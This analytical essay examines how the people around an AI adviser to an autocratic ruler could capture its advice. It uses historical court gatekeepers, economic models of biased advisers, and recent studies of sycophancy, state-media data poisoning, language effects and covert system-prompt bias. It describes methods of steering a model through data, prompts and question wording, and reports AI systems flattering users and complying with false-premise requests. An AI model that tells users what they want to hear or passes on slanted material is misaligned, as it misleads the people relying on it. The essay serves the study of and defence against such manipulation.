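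A provincial governor wrote his report and sent it by messenger straight to the inner palace, often in a locked box to which only he and the emperor had keys. The emperor read it, wrote his reply on it in red ink and returned it to the sender, without a grand secretary drafting the answer or a eunuch copying it. The reports covered local affairs, money, appointments and farming, so an emperor who doubted the official harvest returns could ask a second official in the same province. Neither official needed to know what the other had written, which put Han Fei's advice about separating informants into practice.

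The World of Chinese's *Court Confidential* says that Yongzheng's replies encouraged senior officials to send him as much dirt as possible, and that he used the channel to uncover tax evasion and corruption. He also let many more officials write to him, and they sent more reports than one man could handle. A small office set up to manage supplies and money for military campaigns became the clearing house for his secret correspondence. This office and other small groups of trusted men grew into the Grand Council, the most powerful body in the government.

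The secrecy that protected the emperor's correspondence also protected the people who worked on it. Bartlett, in *Monarchs and Ministers* (1991), found that the Qing Grand Council's early growth depended partly on its being hidden inside the inner court. The dynasty's published statutes did not describe the council until 1818, almost ninety years after it began, and its members kept its secrets out of their own published writings. A summary of the book posted on Douban, a Chinese review site, lists distant wars, a tripling of paperwork and the manipulation of communications among the reasons the council grew.

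The worst abuse came late in the century, when the Qianlong emperor was in his eighties. His favourite, the grand councillor Heshen, had officials send the council a duplicate of what they wrote privately to the emperor, so an official who wanted to complain about Heshen would have had to send him a copy. When Qianlong died in 1799, his son Jiaqing forbade the duplicates and, about two weeks after the death, ordered Heshen to kill himself. Jiaqing had good reason to make Heshen look bad, but the ban itself is evidence that the practice existed.

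Historians disagree about how the council affected the emperors' power. *Monarchs and Ministers* describes ministers whose position grew along with their control of papers. *The Grand Council of the Ch'ing dynasty* (1985) calls it an efficient, autocratic institution that worked under the emperor's direct supervision and helped the dynasty's rulers expand their powers. Each description seems to fit some reigns better than others. Yongzheng read great numbers of reports and answered them in his own hand, so his helpers had little room to mislead him. An old emperor with a trusted favourite was easier to manage through the same office, though this ended within weeks of a change of emperor.

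### Carl Schmitt's corridor to the ruler

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt turned this pattern into a general argument in his *Dialogue on Power and on Access to the Powerful* (1954). Schmitt argued that even the most absolute monarch has to rely on reports and advisers, and that even the cleverest can take in only a small part of the facts, proposals and guesses that arrive every hour. Anyone who supplies that part, whether minister or valet, therefore already shares his power. Schmitt called the space around the ruler an antechamber and the way to his ear a corridor. As one person gains more power, others fight harder over the corridor and he becomes more isolated, until he can reach only the people who indirectly rule him.

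Schmitt thought that good institutions could limit the abuses but never remove the antechamber. In his view, a ruler who angrily turns elsewhere for information only becomes dependent on someone new. His examples are Harun al-Rashid, the caliph who supposedly toured the taverns of Baghdad in disguise to learn the truth, and Frederick the Great of Prussia, who in old age, Schmitt says, would speak openly only to his valet Fredersdorf. Both examples are weak, because the caliph's tours are mostly legend and Fredersdorf died in 1758, when Frederick was in his forties. The palace memorials are much better evidence, because those emperors did build a bypass and the people who ran it became powerful.

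Schmitt also discusses Otto von Bismarck's resignation as German chancellor in 1890. Bismarck claimed the right to talk to anyone he liked, but he wanted to stop Kaiser Wilhelm II from hearing any minister's report unless Bismarck was present. Schmitt sees this quarrel as the core of the resignation letter. Bismarck lost, which suggests that a gatekeeper is much weaker once the ruler knows who controls access to him and is willing to dismiss that person.

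Schmitt had personal reasons for writing about access. He sided with the Nazis after 1933 and defended Hitler's killings of political opponents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*. Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, traces the dialogue to Schmitt's interrogations at Nuremberg and reads it partly as a defence, because Schmitt wanted the Americans to believe he had never had access to power. Grimaldi still considers it an acute description, but he objects that Schmitt treats all power as domination, so that a ruler and his advisers must always be trying to get the better of each other. In Grimaldi's view, depending on other people is not harmful in itself.

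Schmitt says Frederick's valet, Fredersdorf, stayed loyal, which implies that he had influence over Frederick but didn't use it against him. Every operator of an AI adviser will have this kind of influence, and the ruler will find it hard to tell which of them are misusing it.

Stories about captive rulers can also benefit the rulers. Han Fei advised the king to take credit for successes and let his ministers take the blame for errors. A tale of wicked favourites protects an emperor's reputation and lets his officials safely criticise a policy that he may have chosen himself. Some of the best-known captures may therefore have been less complete than they appear in the records.

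### What carries over to an AI adviser

Operators can control what information reaches an AI adviser in almost the same way that courtiers controlled what reached a ruler. A model can't use a document that nobody gives it, just as Tiberius couldn't read a letter that Sejanus had kept back. In the 1980s, the Soviet RYAN programme fed reports from anxious officials into a computerised search for signs of a nuclear attack. Software makes controlling inputs easier. Sejanus had to deal with letters one by one and rely on soldiers to keep quiet, whereas the person who manages the documents a model searches can exclude every hospital record in the country by changing one setting.

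Drafting also gives influence when the adviser is an AI, because its recommendation has much the same role as a grand secretary's slip. The Emirati Cabinet has already approved a way of issuing decisions with support from its AI system. If ministers have dozens of recommendations to review, most will probably pass as written, and whoever wrote the system prompt will have influenced all of them. Summarizing gives influence too, since a ruler who tires of long answers may leave the reading to an aide, much as Zhengde left his papers to Liu Jin.

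An AI adviser gives the ruler some advantages that no emperor had, such as being able to consult it at three in the morning without a secretary or valet in the room. This would have hindered Liu Jin, who relied on choosing when to approach the emperor. But the ruler would still depend on intermediaries, who would now be engineers and data officials instead of secretaries and courtiers.

The ruler can also ask an AI adviser the same question many times. If Tiberius had asked Sejanus twice whether Agrippina was plotting, Sejanus would have realised that the emperor doubted him. In a fresh conversation with no stored memory, an AI adviser has no record of the earlier question, so the ruler can change one word at a time and compare the answers. Small differences prove little, because a language model's output usually involves some randomness. And if hospital records are missing from the collection,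 the answers to a hundred versions of the grain question will all leave them out.

Exact copies of a model would give the ruler a more solid advantage, because the ruler could keep one locked away and compare it with the version in daily use. The comparison would expose changes made after the copy, but not before it. The ruler would also have to trust whoever kept the copy and ran the comparison. The Qing court copied palace memorials for the Grand Council's files, which preserved a record for the emperor and also gave the councillors an archive of his secret business.

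Computer systems can also log every question, every document retrieved and every answer. Such a record would have helped investigators of Sejanus or Heshen, and it could show when a warning about hunger was dropped from a summary. But operators usually keep the logs, and they may be able to read or edit them. Han Fei told rulers to hide their wishes, cover their tracks and conceal their sources. A ruler who types his doubts about the harvest minister into an AI adviser has put them in writing, where an engineer who owes his job to that minister could read them.

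## When does filtering counsel pay, and what does it cost the ruler?

Han Fei told rulers to assume that everyone near them wanted something. Since the early 1980s, economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from such people. They wrote mostly about salesmen, managers and factories, but their models fit a ruler and the operators of his AI adviser fairly well, because the operators know things he doesn't and may have different goals.

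A lot depends on whether the operators can lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, divides most of the theory into models where people can claim anything and models where they can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. An aide who summarises the adviser's answers can write almost anything, but someone who runs the document collection may be able to remove a signed harvest report but not change what it says.

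### When operators can claim anything

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. They found that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's reveals only that the truth lies within a certain range, and the receiver has to guess where in that range it lies.

Suppose the right amount of grain to export lies between 0 (none) and 1 (the most the country could spare), with every amount in that range equally likely. The AI adviser calculates the amount exactly. An aide from the trade ministry delivers its answer, and he always wants exports 0.1 higher than the ruler does. Each man's loss is the square of the distance between the amount exported and the amount he wanted. This is the usual classroom version of the model, and it appears in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare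 and Columbia University. If the right amount is 0.4 and the ruler exports 0.6, the ruler loses 0.2 squared, or 0.04.

The ruler can't believe any exact figure, even though he knows about the aide's bias. If he takes 0.1 off every figure, an aide who expects this will add 0.2 instead of 0.1, and if the ruler then takes off 0.2, the aide will add 0.3.

The ruler can believe a less precise report. Suppose the aide says only that exports should be "low" or "high", and the ruler takes "low" to mean 0 to 0.3 and "high" to mean 0.3 to 1. The ruler then exports the middle of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the right amount is 0.3, the aide wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two decisions, so he doesn't care which word he uses. When the right amount is lower he prefers 0.15, and when it is higher he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie.

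The dividing line has to be at 0.3. If the ruler put it at 0.5, he would export 0.25 or 0.75, and an aide who knew that the right amount was 0.45 would want 0.55 and report "high" to get the closer of the two. A third message wouldn't work, because the aide stays honest only if each range is longer than the one below it by four times his bias, here 0.4. Even if the lowest range had almost no length, the three ranges would need a scale 1.2 long, and this one runs only from 0 to 1.

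Averaged over all possible harvests, the ruler's loss is about 0.031. With no advice he would export 0.5 every year and lose about 0.083, so the biased aide's advice is still much better than none. But the AI had the exact answer, and with that the ruler would have lost nothing. The aide's vagueness leads to large errors in some years. For example, when the right amount is 0.35, the ruler hears "high" and exports 0.65, nearly twice what he should.

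These figures are for the most informative exchange that the aide's bias allows. The Columbia notes state the general result that less informative exchanges are always possible too. In one, the ruler ignores the aide, and the aide, knowing this, tells him nothing useful.

The ruler's suspicion also hurts the aide. His average loss is about 0.041, because exports are imprecise and, on average, lower than he would like. If he could prove he was passing on the exact figure, the ruler would export the right amount and the aide would lose only 0.01. He would therefore gain from a system that stopped him from changing the answer.

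An aide gains most from filtering when the ruler doesn't expect it. If the ruler trusts him completely, the aide can add 0.1 to every figure and get almost exactly what he wants. This is capture, but the ruler loses only about 0.01, a third of what he loses when he knows about the bias and allows for it.

Many officials don't fit this model, because it assumes the aide wants exports to rise and fall with the harvest. A provincial official in 1958 wanted his superiors to believe the harvest was as big as possible, whatever its real size. The MIT notes explain that when a sender's wishes don't depend on the truth, he has to be indifferent between all the messages he sends. An official who always prefers the higher figure is never indifferent, so if he can claim anything, his superiors learn nothing from his claims.

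Squared errors also count exporting too little and exporting too much as equally bad. A country that exports too little loses some foreign currency, but its people may starve if it exports too much. A ruler who cared about that difference would lean towards low exports whenever the aide was vague, and the aide would have even more reason to exaggerate.

### When a ruler should let the adviser decide

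If the ruler loses 0.031 from vague advice but only 0.01 from a bias of 0.1, he might do better to let the aide set the exports. Dessein (2002) showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* that a boss should hand the decision to a better-informed subordinate, instead of asking him for advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large compared with the boss's own uncertainty.

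An aide who makes the decision has no reason to hide anything, so he uses everything the AI has told him. The decision is always 0.1 too high for the ruler but otherwise follows the harvest exactly. Handing over the decision could mean signing whatever recommendation the ruler receives. Doing so can be rational even if the ruler knows that someone has skewed the recommendation.

The table gives the average loss for different amounts of bias in the grain example. A ruler who takes no advice loses 0.083 in every row.

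| Operator's bias | Messages the ruler can believe | Loss if he asks, then decides | Loss if the operator decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.25 | 1, which tells him nothing | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.30 | 1, which tells him nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| 0.40 | 1, which tells him nothing | 0.083 | 0.160 |

Once the bias reaches 0.25, the ruler learns nothing by asking the operator, but he still gains by letting the operator decide until the bias reaches about 0.29. Beyond that, he should ignore the operator and export 0.5 every year.

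Whether a ruler should defer to a biased operator depends on what he already knows. If he is sure from other sources that the right amount lies between 0.4 and 0.6, he can choose 0.5 himself and lose only about 0.003 on average. Deferring to an operator with a bias of 0.1 would lose him three times as much. So a ruler has most reason to defer on the subjects he knows least about, which are also the ones where he is least able to judge how biased the operator is.

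Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interests is extreme. A subordinate who fears a veto goes back to tailoring his proposals to what his boss will accept. This is a problem for an autocrat, because he always has a veto. He can promise not to interfere with grain policy, but the operators know that no court will hold him to it. The Zhengde emperor came close to real delegation when he waved his papers away, though he seems not to have considered how far Liu Jin's wishes differed from his own.

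Formal authority matters less when the ruler only has to answer yes or no. Suppose he wants to export if the harvest scores above 0.5 on the same scale, and the aide wants to export if it's above 0.4. The aide recommends exporting in every year above 0.4. The ruler knows this, but the average harvest in those years is 0.7, so he does better by following the recommendation than by refusing it. He therefore exports in exactly the years the aide would choose, including the one year in ten when he would have said no if he had seen the figures. A ruler who approves dozens of recommendations a week may be in this position with most of them.

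A ruler may also have reason to keep the decision. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses what to investigate. If the ruler lets the expert decide, the expert learns only what he needs to get his own way. If he has to persuade the ruler, he knows that the ruler will discount evidence that suits only the expert, and in some situations this leads him to collect information that is equally useful to both. Asking for advice then works better than delegating. For example, the trade ministry's aide might pay for excellent data on foreign grain prices and never collect any on hunger. A ruler who had given him the decision would have no way to make him want the hunger figures.

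All these results assume the ruler knows how large the bias is. A trusting ruler whose aide has a bias of 0.4 will lose more than he would with no adviser, and the aide will sound as confident as ever. The ruler could look for an aide who shares his goals, although loyal people are often less competent.

### When officials can withhold reports but not forge them

Suppose instead that every harvest report carries a seal that nobody can fake. The harvest has failed in four of a country's ten provinces, but an official in the statistics office removes three of the four reports of failure before they reach the AI adviser's document collection. The adviser finds the seven remaining reports, all of them genuine. Only one describes a failure, so the adviser tells the ruler that the harvest has failed in 14% of provinces.

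A ruler who knows that ten reports are due can work out the true failure rate. He counts the three missing reports as failures, adds the one failure he can see, and gets four out of ten, or 40%. The official has gained nothing by hiding the reports.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) made the general argument with a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misstate them. A buyer who can tell when the salesman is holding something back assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. A salesman with an excellent product will show the evidence. The buyer therefore knows that a silent salesman's product is less than excellent, so a salesman with a good product will want to show his evidence too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of quality, until only the seller of the worst product has no reason to speak.

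The proof starts from the salesman's option to reveal everything, which means he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full facts would. If some of his reports left the buyer with a higher opinion, the buyer would overrate products on average. But a buyer who understands how the salesman behaves doesn't overrate or underrate products on average, so the reports can't mislead him.

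To use this method, the ruler has to know several things, starting with how many reports should exist. Ten provinces are easy to count, but nobody knows how many letters of complaint there should be in a year. Milgrom suggested treating the number of facts as uncertain and impossible to verify, but left that case for others to study.

If reports can be lost by accident, the ruler can't be sure that a missing one was hidden. Suppose that harvests fail in 40% of provinces, that an official hides every failure, and that bad roads and broken computers lose 20% of the reports of good harvests. Out of 100 provinces, the ruler gets no report from 52, 40 because the official hid a failure and 12 because of an accident. He should conclude that each of these provinces has a 77% chance of having had a failed harvest. If accidents destroyed half of the good reports, the figure would drop to 57%. An official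 with failures to hide is therefore better off with an unreliable reporting system and has little reason to repair one.

The ruler must also know which way the official wants to mislead him. A governor who fears dismissal hides bad harvests, but one who hopes for relief grain might hide good ones. If the ruler suspects the second motive, he should count the three missing reports as successes and conclude from the seven documents he has that only 10% of provinces have failed, rather than 40%.

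Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar conclusion in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). A decision-maker who thinks strategically, and who is well informed about the subject and his informants' preferences, may not need his informants to compete with one another. If he is naive or badly informed, competition is generally not enough to protect him unless the informants' interests are sufficiently opposed.

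Even a suspicious and well-informed ruler has limited time to read. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts, and the salesman shows him the most favourable ones. Suppose the ruler reads one page, with room for five provinces. Six of the ten harvests were good, so the summariser fills the page with five of them. The page would have been the same if all ten harvests had been good or if five had failed, so knowing that the summariser picked the best reports doesn't help the ruler tell a good year from a disastrous one. Someone could count the three reports that the official hid, but omissions by an aide who obeys a one-page limit don't look suspicious.

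An AI adviser could make it easier for the ruler to be sceptical, because it can read all ten reports without tiring. But someone has to give it the list of reports due and instruct it to flag any that are missing. Without that instruction, it may calculate a percentage from only the reports it has, and the ruler could mistake the resulting 14% for a reliable finding.

### When a governor bribes the data official

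A ruler who treats every missing report as a failure makes it pointless to hide reports. A governor who wants to hide a bad harvest must then falsely report a good one, and he needs help from the official who checks the figures.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models this kind of arrangement with three people. A worker produces goods, a supervisor checks them, and a boss who can't see their quality relies on the supervisor's report. In Tirole's example, the supervisor is an engineer who counts the faulty pieces in a sample of the worker's output and can forge evidence to make the number look smaller. In the grain example, the governor is the worker, the data official is the supervisor and the ruler is the boss.

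If the ruler can see every payment, he can simply pay the data official a fixed salary, whatever the official reports. The official then gains nothing by lying, so the ruler learns everything the official knows for the price of one salary.

Almost any secret bribe will persuade an official to hide bad news if he earns the same salary whatever he reports. Suppose a governor expects to lose his post over a failed harvest and would pay up to 100 gold pieces to prevent it. If the ruler offers the official 60 gold pieces for every failure he reports, the governor can offer 70, and both the governor and the official are still better off. To outbid the governor, the ruler has to offer more than 100. But a reward that large gives an official who can forge evidence a good reason to invent failures in healthy provinces, or to threaten their governors with doing so.

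In Tirole's example, once the supervisor and the worker can make a secret deal, the boss can't learn anything from the reports, however much he pays, and he wouldn't hire a supervisor. An AI adviser in this position would receive ten reports, all in the proper form and all describing good harvests, so it would have no missing document to flag.

Tirole warns that this is an extreme case, because the boss in his example sees only that the goods have arrived. If the boss can also observe something related to their quality, he can give the supervisor a reason to be strict by tying the supervisor's pay to it. A ruler might cut the data official's pay when grain prices jump in a province that reported a good harvest. China's leaders had no such prices to watch in 1958.

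In Tirole's view, the secret payments usually aren't money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who published studies of a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly in 1963. Managers there found it very hard to get information about the workshops from their foremen, who had to work with the employees every day and mostly sided with them without needing a bribe. A technical engineer also protected the privileges of his maintenance workers.

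Tirole concludes that long working relationships have the drawback of making secret deals easier to keep. He thinks this helps explain why organisations hire outside consultants and why some states have independent civil servants who move from post to post. For a ruler with an AI adviser, it would be a reason to move data officials between provinces before they make friends there. The engineers are harder to move, because few people know how the system works.

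A governor can also pay the data official not to collect evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes money to stop checking at all. The data official would send no surveyors to the province and copy last year's figures. He could then truthfully tell an investigator that he had never seen evidence of a failed harvest.

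### When the AI itself tells the ruler what he wants to hear

In all of these models a person distorts the advice, but in Egorov and Sonin's *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (2026) the AI itself does. The AI has more information than its user. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user thinks he is, so it shades its advice towards what he would like to believe.

A ruler who knows that his AI adviser leans toward what he wants to hear can correct for the predictable part of the bias. If he wants to export grain, he can assume that its view of the harvest is a little too optimistic. But he still learns less than he would from a neutral adviser, because the AI's answers also become less responsive to the facts. If it describes a poor harvest and a middling one in similarly mild terms, he can't tell which he has had, even if he fully understands the bias. A ruler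 who underestimates the bias does worse, because he takes the AI's agreement as evidence about the world.

Egorov and Sonin found that better-informed users get more informative and less slanted answers. They also found that the distortion matters most when a user's wishes conflict with his expectations. Of two rulers who want to export, the one who suspects that the harvest has failed has more to fear from distortion than the one who expects a good harvest, and he also has a greater need for an honest answer.

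The paper is a theoretical model, so it can't measure how strong the effect is in practice, and the experimental evidence is mixed. Cheng et al. (2026) found that AI models asked for personal advice endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Participants who discussed real conflicts with a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the AI. An autocrat could easily come to prefer such an adviser to a blunter one.

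In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann gave AI advice to 1,500 people facing 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered them and favoured arguments for what they were already inclined to do, yet on average it moved their choices away from their first leanings. Only 6 of the 249 experts surveyed had predicted this result while also expecting flattery to push people towards their first leanings. The likeliest explanation is that the AI also raised points people had overlooked, and one point against your own view can count for more than several in its favour. People who used the AI were also more accurate on questions with a right answer. These results are encouraging for a ruler, but no officials controlled which facts the AI could mention to the participants.

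Shading of this kind follows the wishes of whoever is asking, not those of an operator, so it isn't capture. If the ruler changed his mind and wanted to stop exports, a flattering adviser would start recommending caution, while a captured one would keep recommending exports because the trade ministry still wanted them.

Egorov and Sonin show that someone can work out how much an AI responds to the facts by separately varying the wishes and beliefs the user states, even if he can't change the facts. A ruler could ask about grain in four separate conversations, one for each combination of claiming to want exports or not and claiming to expect a good or bad harvest. Large differences between the answers would be a sign of flattery, but the test wouldn't reveal missing provincial reports.

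An operator can also exploit the AI's tendency to please its user. The secretary who types the question could add that the ruler very much hopes to export this year. That one sentence, which might even be true, would let the secretary capture the advice by tilting it towards exports.

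## How can an unaltered model be steered through its data, questions and summaries?

A secretary who tells the AI adviser that the ruler hopes to export grain can bias its advice without altering the model. Other operators can bias the advice by choosing the documents the model reads, writing its standing instructions or shortening its answers. This takes much less skill than training a model. Inspecting the model won't reveal this interference, because the model would still match a copy made on the day it arrived.

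### RYAN, the Soviet computer that watched for war

More than forty years ago, the Soviet leadership relied on a computer model that its own officials supplied with data. The KGB, the Soviet security service, built the model in the 1970s to compare Soviet and American strength and warn the Politburo, the small group that ruled the country, if a surprise nuclear attack was becoming more likely. The model was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a nuclear missile attack, and the name also covers the search for warning signs that went with it.

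The fullest public description of the model is in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The government released it, with deletions, in 2015. According to the board, the model went into service in 1979 and held 40,000 items of data, each with its own weight. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce and currency reserves.

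The program turned all of this into a single score, with American power fixed at 100. Its experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though they would have preferred 70. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would have to tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

People had chosen every part of that calculation. The items reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet specialists believed had decided the Second World War, and these may have been a poor guide to a nuclear war. KGB analysts also assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so bad news about the Soviet economy counted as evidence of danger from America, even if nobody in Washington had changed their plans.

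The score may still have been roughly right about Soviet weakness. The board cites similar American simulations, which suggested that after a surprise attack the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans needed. So the KGB could have entered accurate figures and still given its leaders a false warning, because they wanted to know what America would do and the figures measured only its capabilities.

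Intelligence officers abroad searched for more direct evidence. *A Cold War Conundrum*, a history published by the CIA (1997), dates the alert and the new collection programme to 1981. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, took part until 1989, and *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, contains 233 pages of its files in translation. One of them, *Indicators to recognize adversarial preparations for a surprise nuclear missile attack* (1984), is a forty-page list of signs to watch for in politics, the armed forces, the intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

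A list like this can mislead even when every report is true. Suppose officers check 200 signs a month, and 20 usually look alarming for harmless reasons, such as a ministry working late or a hospital appealing for blood. If an attack were coming, perhaps 120 would look alarming. A computer that has the results of all 200 checks can identify 20 as normal. If the officers send in only the alarming signs, it receives 20 warnings and no record of the other 180 checks.

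KGB officers had reasons to report whatever looked alarming. Oleg Gordievsky, once second in command of the KGB's London station, said after he defected that officers had to report worrying information even when they doubted it. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the same habit in today's autocracies. Local officials hide trouble when leaders demand stability, and exaggerate threats to show how hard they are working when leaders demand vigilance. The search also benefited the KGB itself, which received funding for 300 new posts, according to Unredacted (2014), the blog of a US archive of declassified documents.

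Even American agencies added to the KGB's collection. The FBI told the board that some of them had given their double agents material that a reader could take as evidence of plans for a first strike. The agencies apparently wanted to make the agents convincing, and nobody seems to have asked what the KGB would conclude from it.

The board called the RYAN model's influence on the Politburo "not clear" and found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to military plans. It thought that a single scientific-looking score would have appealed to Politburo members, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. The board and the CIA history both conclude that Soviet fears of an attack were largely genuine, though some observers had dismissed them as propaganda. A more sceptical reading of the Stasi files is that RYAN did not become operational until 1984 and may never have worked fully. If so,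 it could not have raised the alarm during Able Archer, the NATO exercise of November 1983 that is often described as the most dangerous moment of the period.

It would also be a stretch to say that the KGB captured its leaders, who shared the fear and had approved the computer themselves. But an officer who passed on alarms he didn't believe was misleading them to protect his career, much like the officials who invented harvest figures in 1958. Unredacted finds hints in the files that people in both the Stasi and the KGB worried about a lack of "clear-headedness" over RYAN.

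A Politburo member who typed his own question into the computer would have got the same figure of 45. He would have learned more by checking which signs in the catalogue would have counted as good news.

### What state media do to a model

An AI adviser reads documents rather than weighted figures, but whoever chooses the documents has a similar influence over it. Li, Haider and colleagues measured this influence in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), using 118 million articles from state-run and state-funded news outlets. They asked four language models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in English and in the rival claimants' languages. Before each answer, the system fetched the articles closest to the question.

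In one version of the experiment, the system could fetch articles only from the country whose language the question was in, so a question asked in Russian about Crimea returned articles from Russian outlets. The models' answers moved towards that country's claims. The effect was strongest with the English-language articles that governments publish for foreigners. Li and colleagues can't say whether those articles are more slanted or whether the models are more easily swayed in English.

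In another version, the system searched all the claimants' outlets together. Every model then answered more consistently across languages, but the answers agreed least often with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of accuracy. Across all the versions, adding state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 comparisons and raised it in 2. Adding Wikipedia articles instead raised it in 7 of 8.

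Wikipedia is a debatable authority on who owns a disputed island, and the models were already old when the study came out, so the exact effect sizes may not apply to a new system. The general result should still worry a ruler. If he has several ministries add their reports to the AI adviser's collection, his answers will depend less on any one ministry. But if they all exaggerate the harvest, he will get the same exaggeration however he asks.

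State media also reach a model much earlier, through the web pages its supplier uses in pretraining. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared a large collection of Chinese web text, of the kind developers train models on, with about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million documents that shared long passages with those articles. These made up 1.64% of the collection, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share reached 24%.

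Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were elsewhere on the web, where other people had copied or quoted the official wording. A developer who blocked every official site would therefore keep most of this material.

Waight and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama 2, an openly available model that had seen little Chinese, on three kinds of Chinese documents: news articles scripted by the government, other state-controlled articles on the same subjects and dates, and random web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original did almost 80% of the time. The other documents also made its answers more favourable, but less so.

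Training on 64,000 scripted articles clearly changed some of the model's answers. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the trained copy answered that China is a democratic country. This experiment altered the model, but a supplier could produce a similar slant by accident if it gathered web pages without checking them. The government that bought the finished product would have no untouched version to compare it with.

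Waight and colleagues also looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of a particular language. In countries with a less free press, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. Messing (2026), one of the study's authors, repeated the test on current models and found a very strong correlation (−0.89) between press freedom and favourable answers. The correlation can't prove that the press caused the difference, because countries with a free press also differ from the others in many other ways. But together with the training experiment, it makes state media the most likely explanation.

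The problem is worst for rulers whose language has few speakers online. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 0.19% of the English web text in a 2025 collection, but 7.8% of the Belarusian text in a similar collection, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 17.8% of the Uyghur. They also found that the share of English state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the latest rise happened because independent public broadcasters stopped letting companies copy their pages, while most government-controlled outlets still allowed it.

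An autocrat who has censored his country's newspapers for twenty years could therefore ask an AI adviser how popular he is and get an answer it partly learned from those newspapers. His own censorship would have misled him, so this isn't capture by the adviser's operators.

Capture begins when someone selects the material to suit himself, which can look the same as selecting it for good reasons. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a model for European languages filtered Russian state propaganda out of their training text, along with Russian pages on certain topics, because Russian law had suppressed one side of the argument on those topics. Their reasons were public and seem sound. An official could use the same kind of filter to remove every complaint about his ministry, and give the same explanation.

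A ruler might distinguish citizens' self-censorship from an official's deletions by comparing different departments' collections of documents. If citizens are afraid to write about hunger, the subject will be missing from almost any collection of the country's web pages. If one official has removed the hunger reports, another department's collection may still contain them. The comparison fails when both departments copied their documents from the same source, or when their heads are equally scared.

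A retrieval collection can leave records, such as a list of its contents and a log of deletions. The ruler can check these against the reports he knows are due, such as the harvest reports that an official withheld. He can check much less of the pretraining data, because the makers of the leading commercial models don't publish exactly what text they used. Typing his own questions won't help with either, because the documents have already been chosen.

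### How the question changes the answer

A ruler who types his own questions removes the risk that a secretary will reword them. His own wording can still affect the answers, and sometimes the language he writes in does too.

Waight and colleagues put the same political questions to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared each pair of answers, which had been translated into the same language and stripped of labels. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. When the questions had nothing to do with China, they picked that answer about half the time, as they would have by guessing.

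More capable models showed a bigger difference. When an AI judged the answers, it rated the one to the Chinese question as more favourable 73% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84% for its successor GPT-4o. For Anthropic's models, the figures were 69% for the smaller one and 88% for the larger. In Messing's newer tests, every current model he tried was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

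A ruler's secretary could use this by translating a question before he enters it, and could truthfully say he hadn't changed its meaning. A ruler who knows a foreign language could also use it as an easy check on his own state media. If the AI adviser's answer about his farm policy is favourable in his own language but doubtful in English, at least one of the answers depends on what the model has read. He shouldn't assume that the English one is right, because foreign governments publish in English too. The check would also be of little use if the supplier had trained the model to give the official line in every language. When Messing tested nine current models, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

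A false statement inside a question can do more damage than the choice of language. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five language models illogical medical requests. One request said that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen, so the note would tell patients to replace a drug with the same drug. The models had the information needed to detect the error, but some wrote the note every time.

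The models did better when the researchers told them they could refuse and asked them to recall the relevant facts first. This suggests the models had put more weight on doing what the user asked than on whether the request made sense. Newer models may catch this mistake, but grain exports are harder to check than drug names. If a trade official enters, "Reserves are sufficient, so draft a plan for raising exports," the AI adviser may produce a well-made plan without checking the reserves.

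If the system stores each question exactly as it arrived, a ruler who remembers what he asked can quickly check whether someone reworded it. The record helps less when he wrote the false premise himself, perhaps because a minister had told him that reserves were sufficient. An official who knows that the ruler types his own questions therefore has good reason to talk to him just before he writes them.

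### Hidden instructions, and the case of Grok

The system prompt reaches the model along with every question, including those the ruler types himself. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how such instructions can affect people's decisions. About 300 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot about political subjects, and some of them divided a city's money among departments as if they were its mayor. For some participants, the researchers had secretly told the chatbot to answer as a radical member of one party.

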